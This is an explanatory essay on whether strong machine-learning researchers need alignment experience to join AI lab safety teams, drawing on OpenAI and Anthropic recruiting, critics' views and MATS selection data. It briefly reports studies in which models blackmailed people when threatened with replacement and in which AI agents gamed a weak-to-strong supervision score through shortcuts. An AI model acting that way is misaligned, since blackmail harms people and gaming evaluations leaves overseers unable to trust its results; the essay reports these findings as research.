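# Do strong machine-learning researchers need alignment experience to join AI lab safety teams?

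## What the labs have asked for, 2023 to 2026

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. The companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have safety teams of researchers and engineers who work on alignment or on preventing severe harm from models. Alignment is a young field and few people have worked in it, so these teams recruit from across machine learning (ML), the branch of computer science in which systems learn from data. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly told technical people that they can start safety work without having done any alignment research, though this may not hold for every job.

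Most of the daily work looks like ordinary ML research. Jan Leike, who became OpenAI's head of alignment in 2021, described his team's work to the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2023. Everyone wrote code and ran experiments, preferably many small ones in quick succession. People nearer the research end of the job decided which experiment to run next, while those nearer the engineering end built the tools and set up and debugged large training runs on models such as GPT-4. Most of the team moved between the two as projects changed.

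The difference is the purpose of the experiments. In one project from a fellowship program at Anthropic, researchers put 16 models into simulated companies where they could send email and read sensitive information, and threatened them with replacement or gave them conflicting goals. Models from several labs behaved harmfully, including by blackmailing people. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company's permanent team builds methods, environments and datasets for training its model Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and tests whether Claude stays that way in many different circumstances.

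People often confuse three possible requirements for a lab safety job. Alignment experience means having done alignment research, in a job, a fellowship or published work. Alignment knowledge means knowing the field's problems, arguments and past results, which a person can learn from reading alone. Risk motivation means caring about reducing severe risks from AI. A physicist who has followed the literature for years has the knowledge without the experience, and an engineer who worries a great deal about AI may have neither. ML skill is separate from all three, and the recruiting documents changed most on this point between 2023 and 2026.

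### OpenAI's call to ML researchers

*Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, July 2023) announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, would lead the team, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date. The standard technique at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. That works only while people can tell good answers from bad, and OpenAI expected them to lose that ability as AI systems became smarter than them. The company planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, check it thoroughly, and then run it on a very large scale.

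OpenAI's hiring pitch follows from its research plan. The company called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and thought great ML experts would be critical to solving it, even if they weren't already working on alignment. It told people who had succeeded in ML but never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!" If the research consists of training models, including some deliberately bad ones, and measuring whether tests catch the bad ones, then someone who has spent years training models already has the skills that are hardest to learn.

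Leike made the same claim in the Twitter thread accompanying the announcement, asking for the world's best ML talent and inviting engineers, researchers and research managers to apply. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the thread in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* and rejects its premise, arguing that alignment is a multidisciplinary problem. Leike also mentioned that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one. Newcomers would therefore work with people who had alignment experience, and two of the team's leaders had chosen the research plan before any newcomer arrived. OpenAI was waiving the requirement for its next hires, which is a weaker claim than saying a team can do without alignment experience.

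Leike gave two long interviews around then. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, he said the team had about 20 people and would have perhaps 30 by the end of the year. He said it particularly wanted ML researchers and engineers who "haven't really worked that much on alignment before". He went further with 80,000 Hours, saying that applicants needed no PhD, even for research scientist posts. They did not need to have worked on alignment either, he said, and "it might be good if you didn't", because a newcomer would see the problems afresh. He added that recruits ought to know some things about alignment but could learn them after they arrived.

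That last remark shows that OpenAI did not require alignment experience but wanted hires to gain alignment knowledge eventually. Leike gave two reasons for waiving the experience. Most of the people the team was trying to hire had not worked on alignment, simply because so few people had, and ML skill was the core expertise. The shortage would justify the waiver even if alignment experience were extremely valuable, but this reason weakens as the field grows. Only the remark about core expertise amounts to the skill-transfer view, the claim that ML skill is most of what alignment work needs and that people can learn the rest on the job. Leike qualified that view, telling AXRP that some alignment tasks look unlike ordinary ML engineering.

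The backgrounds Leike hoped to see were all technical. An ML PhD was the traditional way in. A scientist or engineer from another field could learn by spending six months reimplementing published ML papers, and Leike thought an ML engineer at a technology company who wanted to switch had "a really good profile". Managers would ideally have led a research team in another part of ML. Leike suggested that people who were not ready build skill in a research engineering job at another company, and he never advised them to go away and read about alignment.

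Leike said the "bigger filter" was that applicants should really care about the problem, though they also had to be very good at coding and ML. The interviews focused more on those skills. Applicants sent a CV and a statement of why they wanted to do the work, then had a technical screening and an introductory chat with somebody from the team. The on-site round had two to four coding or ML interviews and one on culture fit, with some variation by job and background. Leike listed no interview on alignment itself, though applicants' concern about risk could come up in the statement, the chat and the culture interview.

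Leike advised anyone in doubt to apply, and he agreed with the host, Rob Wiblin, that missing a good candidate was worse than considering a poor one. A company that takes this view will word its calls for applicants as broadly as it can. Although the waiver is then good evidence that people without alignment experience may apply, it is rather poor evidence that they get hired.

In December 2023 OpenAI extended the offer to people it did not employ. Its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million program in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half for a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no alignment experience, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for people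 new to alignment. Applications closed on February 18, 2024. On the page with the detailed terms, OpenAI again described the problem as a solvable one in machine learning. A grant is a lighter commitment than a job, because the researcher doesn't have to move and the funder risks only money.

### Anthropic's fellowships and residencies

Anthropic was seeking people from outside ML before it had a safety fellowship. By April 2024, its *Resident* advertisement offered a residency of six to twelve months to people in other fields who "could have lots of impact if they transitioned into ML". The ML requirements were lower, but applicants still had to know Python, linear algebra and calculus and be able to implement the basic ideas of deep learning. Anthropic assumed they had probably done a lot of self-study to reach that level. It also wanted them to care about making AI safe.

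The Fellows program followed in December 2024. In the first call, Anthropic offered 10 to 15 people six months of full-time research with a mentor from the company, and hoped each would produce a safety paper as first or joint first author. The program was mainly for mid-career technical professionals but was open to others. Anthropic cited its record of about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, many of which had appeared at top venues.

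Unlike Leike, Anthropic hedged on alignment experience. It called prior exposure to safety research "valuable" but said it was "just as interested in" newcomers with exceptional technical ability and a genuine commitment to, or interest in, safe AI. Read strictly, the two statements conflict, since anything valuable should settle a close decision. Anthropic probably saw experience as one way to demonstrate ability and commitment, and newcomers had to demonstrate them some other way.

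Over the next two years, Anthropic loosened its ML requirement. By mid-2025 it told applicants they needed no prior experience in AI safety or ML, although it still listed strong programming, "particularly in Python and machine learning frameworks", among the marks of a good fit. In the job description current in January 2026, the firm requirements were fluent Python and four months of full-time availability. Anthropic listed experience with deep learning frameworks, empirical ML projects and large language models among the things strong candidates "may also have". The same list included experience in one of the program's research areas, so alignment experience remained a plus. In the call for the cohort starting in January 2027, Anthropic told applicants they needed no PhD, ML experience or published papers, and mentioned successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity.

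A qualification can decide who gets a place even when it is optional. Rumage (2026) reported in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* that applicants stand a better chance if they have a strong technical background and a work history in the relevant stream, such as AI safety or AI security. Candidates go through reference checks, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, and the discussion is presumably easier for somebody who has done alignment research. Motivation to reduce AI risk has remained among the criteria. When USC Viterbi, the engineering school of the University of Southern California, advertised the January 2027 cohort to its students, the two main conditions it listed were strong Python and an interest in reducing the potentially catastrophic consequences of advanced AI.

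That notice was for recent and soon-to-be graduates, whereas the first call was for mid-career professionals. Anthropic opened a new round of its Residency for senior people in the autumn of 2026, with applications due by November 22. It wanted professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior (staff-level) engineers who hoped to work full-time on making AI safe and beneficial. They needed no background in ML. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, pay at a rate equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and include a mentor, a computing budget and time to study modern ML and safety research. So the company still thinks residents need alignment knowledge, but it pays them while they acquire it. The summary on the listing site Jobmeerkat, *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), lists motivation to make AI safe and experience leading ambitious technical work as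 requirements, and publications in ML or AI safety as "nice to have".

Anthropic's reasoning for the Residency is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's in 2023. Leike's team treated building and debugging ML experiments as the scarce skill. Anthropic now argues that as models improve, research depends more on choosing good questions and setting a direction, and that senior people in other quantitative fields are often good at this already. If so, a strong ML researcher still needs no alignment experience to get started, but has less of an advantage over a strong physicist than in 2023.

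One recent program does not even require a quantitative background. In its October 2026 advertisement, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, Anthropic sought philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers and policy researchers for four months, at $100,000 to $167,000. Applicants need a PhD or equivalent research experience in their own subject and hands-on practice with Claude. The minimum qualifications do not include ML experience, alignment experience or motivation to reduce AI risk, though applicants should be excited about AI reasoning well in their field. This is only partly a safety post, since fellows spend much of their time evaluating and improving how Claude reasons about their discipline.

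### Fellowships and full-time jobs

OpenAI waived alignment experience in 2023, and Anthropic waived both experience and ML background in 2026. These waivers do not show that the labs' standards have been falling, because they come from different companies and cover different kinds of post. OpenAI was filling full-time jobs, and Leike told 80,000 Hours that the team meant to invest in the people it hired and did not plan to take on twenty and keep ten. Anthropic's broadest waivers apply to placements of six months or less, and in the first Fellows call the company said that fellows would not officially be its employees.

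A lab's entry requirements for a fellowship don't establish what it requires for a permanent job. The lab can observe fellows closely for months before deciding whether to offer them one, and by then they have done alignment research under its mentors. Anthropic could require alignment experience for every permanent research job without requiring it of any fellow.

Anthropic has been less specific about permanent posts. In July 2025, it told applicants on its *Join the team* page that it expected ML experience for some roles but that many technical staff had arrived without it. By January 2026, it reported on its *Shape how AI meets the world* page that about half of its technical staff had no prior ML experience. It encouraged applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of a resume. The figure covers all technical staff, though, and the proportion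 among alignment researchers could be quite different. It also concerns only ML experience, and a company can hire many people who are new to ML for its infrastructure and still prefer alignment experience on its alignment team.

Some full-time safety jobs call for expertise outside both ML and alignment research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reported in July that Anthropic was hiring analysts to keep its AI from helping anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Knowledge of weapons presumably counts for more in that work than a research record in either field.

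In 2023, OpenAI made what is still the clearest waiver of alignment experience for a full-time research job on a lab safety team. Half of Leike's argument for it was that hardly anyone had such experience. Many more people have it now, and Anthropic's Fellows program alone has had more than 200 participants since early 2025. Fellowship rules don't show whether a given post at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind now requires alignment experience, prefers it or leaves it out. But a lab that wants it can find it much more easily than Leike could, and an ML researcher who applies without it may have to compete with former fellows.

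## The arguments: which skills carry over and which may not

The skill-transfer view holds only if much of alignment work consists of ML experiments, people with alignment experience are too few to run them all, and ML researchers can quickly learn whatever they don't know about alignment. If newcomers also bring fresh ideas, as Leike hoped, their inexperience is a small advantage.

Alignment researchers were clearly scarce in 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, estimated that year that the world had about 300 of them and perhaps 100,000 ML researchers. Both numbers were rough, but the conclusion would hold even if the ratio were off by a factor of ten. A lab that required alignment experience could have grown only by hiring from the few other groups doing the same work, which would not have added to the world's supply of alignment researchers. The shortage has eased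 since, so the argument now depends more on its other premises.

The evidence on fresh ideas is mixed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a small community whose members share funders, friends and sometimes houses, and whose ideas get little outside scrutiny. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a model's internal computations produce its answers. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, have complained that trainees in mechanistic interpretability kept reinventing existing methods because they didn't engage with mainstream academic venues. Other researchers warned that work on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own ends, could repeat the mistakes of ape-language studies 50 years ago, when confirmation bias misled well-meaning scientists.

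An outside ML researcher might well catch mistakes like these, because outsiders know things the insiders don't. The trainees went wrong by not reading what others had done, and a newcomer who skips the alignment literature can reinvent things just as easily. Neither case shows that inexperience in alignment is an advantage.

### Running experiments and choosing them

Leike divided alignment work into two parts on AXRP while explaining which parts he hoped to automate. One was ordinary ML research: implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results, much as people do when they only want to make a model more capable. The other was deciding what to do. This included large questions, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight (using AI to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone), and small ones, such as what to try next after finishing a paper or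 which script to run now.

A strong ML researcher can run the experiments from the start, but Leike did not claim that ML skill was enough for choosing them. He expected help with those choices to have a large effect because, he said, alignment was "still so vague and confusing" and experts disagreed about the most promising directions.

Alignment researchers disagree about where the field should go, so a newcomer can't learn the right answers from colleagues in six months, and even ten years of experience doesn't guarantee good judgement on the question. Experience does teach a researcher which ideas have failed and what the standard objections are, but much of that is in print, so a newcomer can learn a good deal of it by reading.

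One question in alignment research is whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Nobody can yet test whether people could oversee a superhuman AI system, so researchers use a small model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the system. They train the large model on the small model's labels, including the mistakes, and check whether it merely imitates the small model or outperforms it.

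Leike described an early version to AXRP. His team split existing datasets into easy problems, which a small model got right, and harder ones, then tried to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole set. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI's plan solved any of the hard problems, but he said anyone pursuing such a plan should begin by getting a less capable system to align a more capable one.

The usual score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Let W be the weak teacher's accuracy, C the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers, and S its accuracy after it trains on the teacher's labels. Then

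PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

The score is 0.5 if the teacher is at 60%, the student at 70% and the ceiling at 80%. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had tried this with two small open models, which had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23.

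Nearly all of that week's work required only ML skill, so a good ML researcher who had never heard of alignment could have done it. The tasks included training the models, keeping the test answers out of the training data, trying different settings and noticing when a gain was only noise.

Before the experiment, somebody also had to judge that a small model is a fair substitute for a human supervisor, although the two may make different mistakes. A small model mostly gets things wrong because a problem is too hard for it. People also reward answers that merely sound right, and Leike worried that a strong model might learn to produce those. Somebody then had to decide what a high score would allow researchers to do. Leike thought they could use a method that worked either to train a model or to check one trained some other way. Someone who has read the arguments about oversight will raise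 these questions sooner and may redesign the experiment because of the answers.

An ML background helps with some of the judgement too. Wen and colleagues later gave the same problem to AI agents, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, describes how some of them cheated. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer every time. Another found that it could run the code it was supposed to assess and read off the result. Tricks like these raise the score without any supervision. ML researchers have dealt with shortcuts and leaks in their data for decades, and a careful one would recognise both. Researchers need a different kind of knowledge to decide whether they could learn much about supervising superhuman AI from a score achieved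 without cheating.

### What the critics want instead

Three well-known critics of this kind of recruiting each look for different things in a recruit, but none asks for years in an alignment job.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and many prominent alignment researchers credit his writing with bringing them into the field. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote that a funder could not get great alignment work by paying geniuses from other fields $5 million each. Such people made their names in fields where everyone soon learns whether a result is good, and they might do less well without that feedback. He thought they probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties lay, and that neither they nor the funders could tell good alignment work from bad.

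ML is a fairly clear example of a field with fast feedback, since researchers can measure whether a model's error rate falls. Yudkowsky thinks work on aligning superhuman systems lacks this feedback, because researchers may not get another try after the first serious failure and many of the problems won't appear in weaker models. Some have already appeared, as in the experiments where models resorted to blackmail, so researchers can at least study those now.

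Leike was much more hopeful about feedback. He told AXRP that alignment researchers could already measure progress, for example by running randomised trials of oversight methods, and that even imperfect measures let them improve step by step. He didn't think this would be enough to align superintelligence, but he thought it had a good chance of producing the AI alignment researcher that OpenAI planned to build. The two men's views on hiring differ because they disagree about how much alignment work can be turned into experiments with a meaningful score. The more of it that can, the more useful an ML background is.

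Yudkowsky conceded that very talented people who are genuinely interested and "have done their reading" have better odds of making core contributions than a random person. Those conditions amount to alignment knowledge and some motivation. He also wrote that the field was making no real progress and had no way to recognise progress if it happened, and on that view years of alignment experience would not be much of a qualification.

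He set a far higher bar in the same list, writing that he found it hard to expect real alignment work from anyone who had waited for someone else's argument before seeing the problem. Other fields don't generally require this, and most scientists learn of their field's central problem from a teacher. The test is a poor way to staff a team, though it might identify the rare person who could found a field.

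Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI about the shortage and saw "great need for more ML talent working on alignment". He called the problem multidisciplinary, meaning that people would implement the solution largely in ML but that other skills were also in short supply. His objections to OpenAI's plan suggest the kind of thinking he had in mind. For instance, penalising a model for bad behaviour that tests detect may teach it to behave badly in ways the tests miss. An ML researcher can easily follow that reasoning, but most ML work gives little practice in it because most models do not strategically evade oversight.

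He also thought OpenAI's skills and resources made it uniquely suited to finding a solution similar to its own plan, and much less likely to find a very different one. Hiring for ML skill makes a team better at carrying out its current plan but does rather little to help it notice that it needs another.

Mowshowitz's hiring advice focused on motivation. He would have favoured people who "fully bought into the difficulty and dangers of the problem", because he thought OpenAI had failed to build a culture of safety and the new team was a chance to start one. He encouraged researchers working on making models more capable to consider the move, provided they were ready to take a stand and resign if they had to. Leike similarly wanted recruits who cared about the problem. But people who care about it can still give way under commercial pressure, and their record in ML or alignment is little help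 in predicting whether they will.

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth criticized what people work on once they join the field. He compared most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. In his example, a computer science graduate named Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. She learns why it is so hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves into governance. Bob, another graduate, spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. He produces small but visible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, although nobody can easily measure whether he has made the world safer. Wentworth argues that, over time, people like Alice leave and the field fills up with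 people like Bob.

A strong ML researcher may feel this pressure more than a new graduate does, because they have built a career on results that reviewers can see. Alignment experience doesn't protect against it. If Wentworth is right, the people with the longest publication records in alignment are disproportionately those who, like Bob, chose easy problems, so a lab that hires on those records will hire more people like him.

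Wentworth's remedy is technical skill at about the level of a physics postdoc. He said that a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including ML, does not convey comparable general skill. He did not require the credential itself, and has only an undergraduate degree. He also wanted physicists who moved into alignment to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, which is nearly the opposite of asking for alignment experience. This is the harshest of the three criticisms for ML researchers because it implies that even a strong ML background may be the wrong preparation.

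Wentworth gave little evidence for the comparison with physicists beyond his impression of the people he had met, including those at a theory conference called ILIAD. He also said at the start that he would mostly assume the field was misdirected. In a later review under the post, one reader wrote that much of what Wentworth condemned was "correct prioritization by tractability" and that he had got verifiable facts wrong, including the technical background of participants in MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established mentors. The reader added that most work in any field is poor and that a few people do good work anyway. Another reviewer found parts of the post insightful but thought people could do great alignment work by following their curiosity and a well-developed research taste, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

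The reply about tractability holds only if the easy problem is relevant to the hard one, and Wentworth himself acknowledged that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. Weak-to-strong supervision is tractable because its results can be scored. It is useful if small models resemble human supervisors closely enough, and people can reasonably disagree about that. A newcomer who works on it because a lab assigned it is relying on someone else's judgement of the resemblance.

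### When AI runs the experiments

In the same 2023 AXRP interview in which he asked for ML researchers, Leike predicted that their most obvious skill, designing and running experiments, would become less scarce. He expected ML in general to get very good at automating it. His own team would try to automate the harder part, working out what alignment research to do. At the time, GPT-4 was too weak to be of much use.

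By 2026 much of this had happened at Anthropic, where Leike now does alignment research. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share at more than 80% in May 2026, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported in October, from the company's stock-market filing, that it had reached 90%. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

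In the one close look outsiders have had, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

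Claude is strongest at the tasks ML engineers would find most familiar. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

The weak-to-strong study allows a comparison between human researchers and AI agents on alignment research. After the two researchers had reached a score of 0.23, Wen and colleagues, including Leike, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. Within five days the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on code. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a full-scale Claude model, it made no measurable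 difference.

People still set the aim of the work by choosing the problem, the data and the scoring metric. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, according to Anthropic, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored somewhat below 0.7, a little under three times the human result. The directions therefore seem to have raised the score by more than the researchers had managed in a week of running experiments themselves.

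In June 2026 Anthropic described the remaining human advantage, "for now", as taste and judgement in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Its Residency for senior people from other fields follows from the same view. Wen and colleagues expect the hardest part of alignment research to become designing evaluations that agents can work towards without gaming them.

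A strong ML researcher already has some of this judgement. Years of running experiments teach researchers which results to distrust, and building benchmarks shows them how models exploit flaws in a test. An engineer whose main strengths are writing code quickly and debugging training runs has more to lose as AI does more of that work. Subject knowledge also seems to make AI more useful to the person directing it. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If that holds for safety research, knowing the alignment literature is more useful now than when researchers spent most of their day on code.

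Judgement may not stay scarce either. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Its best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had erred and another copy of Claude did the judging. Those biases are less likely to explain the improvement between the two models.

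Anthropic has also suggested that agents might make up for poor taste by trying a very large number of ideas. That requires a reliable way to tell which ideas worked, and the company concedes that most alignment problems are "fuzzier" than weak-to-strong supervision. For those problems, someone has to work out what counts as progress before the agents can be much use. Most ML researchers have had little practice at this because they usually work with existing benchmarks.

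## What hiring managers say and what selection data show

MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors, has twice asked employers what kind of researcher they lack. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. They promised interviewees anonymity and published a "distilled consensus", so readers can't tell how many of the interviewees behind any finding worked at a lab.

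According to the study, researchers fall into three types, though few people fit one perfectly. A Connector is a conceptual thinker who links theory to current experiments and uses their own theoretical ideas to choose what to test. Paul Christiano, who invented several of the field's methods for overseeing AI, is one example. An Iterator, such as Ethan Perez of Anthropic, is a strong experimentalist who gets results quickly and uses each one to decide what to try next. An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but contributes mostly by managing people and projects and by communicating.

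Interviewees at the labs were most excited about experienced Iterators with a strong ML background. Their safety teams had a large backlog of experiments to run, plus questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments, and a good Iterator could work through both without much help. Nearly every lab post also required very good software engineering, because newcomers have to navigate an enormous codebase. Few employers of any kind wanted Connectors, and at small organisations the founder usually filled that role already.

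The labs wanted experience running experiments, which is different from alignment experience. According to yams and colleagues, Iterators had almost always proved themselves in another field first. They still needed alignment knowledge, and an outsider could take six months or more to get up to speed. Hiring a Connector from outside was "nearly impossible", because people get better at reasoning about AI safety mainly by doing a lot of it. Leike drew a similar distinction between running experiments and choosing them. This division suggests that a lab could waive alignment experience much more safely for people who run experiments than for people who choose them.

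A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed in a comment under the study. That team's most important vacancy was for a manager, and the commenter thought the study undervalued research engineers, who had made one of the team's main papers possible. One of the interviewers replied that each manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. So a team can need a manager most urgently and still need many more Iterators than managers.

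### Fewer supervisors and stricter hiring

At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It called its report "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". Many talented junior researchers were now arriving, but there were too few senior people to supervise them. Employers had become very selective and preferred people who could work with little supervision from the start. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague who had worked with the candidate. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

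Employers did not name alignment experience as a requirement, but their way of checking candidates favours people who have it. The references that mattered came from well-known AI safety researchers, and the usual way to get one is to do alignment research with them. A strong ML researcher without that experience still has an advantage over a recent graduate if they have led projects for years, because they need less supervision. They can perhaps also get a useful reference from former co-authors who now work on a lab's safety team.

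The labs distinguished safety research from the job of building safety methods into a product without making the model worse at anything else. They filled the product jobs largely with their own engineers. They could consider outsiders for research, especially those who had specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models, or were strongly committed to the mission.

Interviewees also thought automation was raising hiring standards. Junior engineers often accept bad AI-written code that senior engineers notice. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. If they are right, demand will shift from the researchers labs can most easily recruit from elsewhere in ML to those who need the longest immersion in alignment.

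BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, put similar questions to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. The managers wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. They did not ask for years of safety experience, because few people have it, and would accept an excellent record on similar projects elsewhere. Candidates had to explain in their own words why the work mattered, and ideally had already made career choices that reflected that view.

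The organisations in BlueDot's interviews had fewer than 50 staff. They stressed motivation partly because they could not match the salaries of big technology companies, a reason that doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. A rich lab may have more reason to check motivation, since more people will apply for the money, but the interviews don't show whether it does.

All three sets of interviews record what employers said they wanted. A manager can believe that alignment experience is unnecessary and still choose an applicant who has it over one who seems equally good. The interviewers also had a stake in the answers. MATS, which runs a fellowship, reported that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring, and BlueDot concluded that the biggest barrier for capable newcomers was a lack of context, which its own free course supplies. Both findings may well be true, but *Talent Constraints in AI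 Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the published evidence, found that the only available sources were often outdated or unreliable.

Job advertisements are a partial check on the interviews. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Weronika Zurek counted the skills that 80,000 Hours attached to listings on its job board over three years. Of 645 posts at AI companies, 49% were labelled information security, 39% software engineering and 37% research, with some posts given more than one label. The figures support what interviewees said about engineering, but they include many security jobs, and the labels don't record whether a post required alignment experience.

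### The formula MATS used

The best test would compare applicants with and without alignment experience for the same lab job, but the labs do not appear to have published such a comparison. The nearest substitute is *MATS fellow selection*, a set of 31 analyses dated May 10, 2026. It is unsigned and on a separate website, but MATS (2026) almost certainly produced it, because it uses private application records and mentors' ratings from several cohorts and credits one step to "Sanyu". MATS lists a Sanyu Rajakumar as the manager who runs its applications.

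The work seems to be an internal draft, and its tables are more reliable than its commentary. For example, MATS concluded that mentors almost never ranked applicants with the lowest scores, but the adjacent table shows that mentors ranked 19% of the bottom tenth.

The formula is real, and MATS used it. For the summer 2026 cohort, a language model graded applicants to the empirical track, which covers experimental research, on a scale from 0 to 4. As *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* explains, MATS combined the grades into one number and used it to decide whose applications mentors would see:

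Score = 0.50 × m × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

R stands for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. Half of T is ML engineering, and the rest is software engineering and mathematics. The multiplier m is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant.

The multiplier measures how well an applicant's experience matches the work of the mentors they applied to, so "direct" experience does not have to be in alignment research. An ML researcher who has spent years attacking image classifiers might count as direct for a mentor who studies attacks on language models, while someone with an interpretability fellowship might count as only adjacent for the same mentor.

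Suppose one applicant is a strong ML researcher with modest soft skills, and the other is weaker technically but has worked on exactly the mentor's subject.

| Applicant | R | T | S | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ML researcher | 4 | 4 | 2 | adjacent | 3.40 |
| Weaker applicant | 3 | 3 | 3 | direct | 3.00 |
| The same ML researcher | 4 | 4 | 2 | distant | 2.90 |

The first score is 3.40, the sum of 1.70 for experience (0.50 × 0.85 × 4), 1.40 for technical execution and 0.30 for soft skills. Having only adjacent experience lowers the ML researcher's score by 0.30 points, and they still win comfortably, but distant experience lowers it by 0.80, which is enough to make them lose. Under these rules, a strong researcher without alignment experience could do well by applying to mentors whose work resembles their own.

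MATS chose the weights by judgement, then checked how well the score predicted mentors' choices. Among applicants whom mentors saw, a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for the whole empirical track is 82%, but that is inflated because low scores usually kept applications from reaching mentors.

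When MATS fitted the weights to the data, research skills (after the multiplier) rose from 50% of the total to 57%, and ML engineering fell from 17.5% to zero. This counts against the skill-transfer view, since it implies that mentors cared about research ability and hardly at all about ML engineering. However, the calculation included only 65 applicants whom mentors had ranked, all of whom had already passed a filter that rewarded ML engineering. The skill may matter a great deal for passing that filter and little afterwards. MATS also reports that mentors in interpretability favoured mathematics and research skills, while those working on oversight and control gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills.

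MATS may no longer use the formula. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it described central tests of research taste and technical implementation, followed by mentors' own review, and did not mention a composite score.

### Motivation, experience and references

MATS tells applicants that prior AI safety experience is "helpful but not required". It does expect them to be familiar with AI risk already, and says it looks for people committed to reducing that risk, "not just a general career in AI". Of the three requirements, MATS asks for alignment knowledge and risk motivation but not alignment experience.

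The summer 2026 application tested the first two together by asking people to rank a list of AI risks. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes how MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. The score therefore measures agreement with MATS's view of the risks, and someone who had read the literature could score well without caring much about the risks themselves.

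The correlation between this score and whether any mentor ranked the applicant was 0.139, so the score accounted for about 2% of the variance in the outcome. But mentors ranked 3.8% of applicants whose scores were in the lowest fifth and 15.1% of those in the highest fifth, a fourfold difference.

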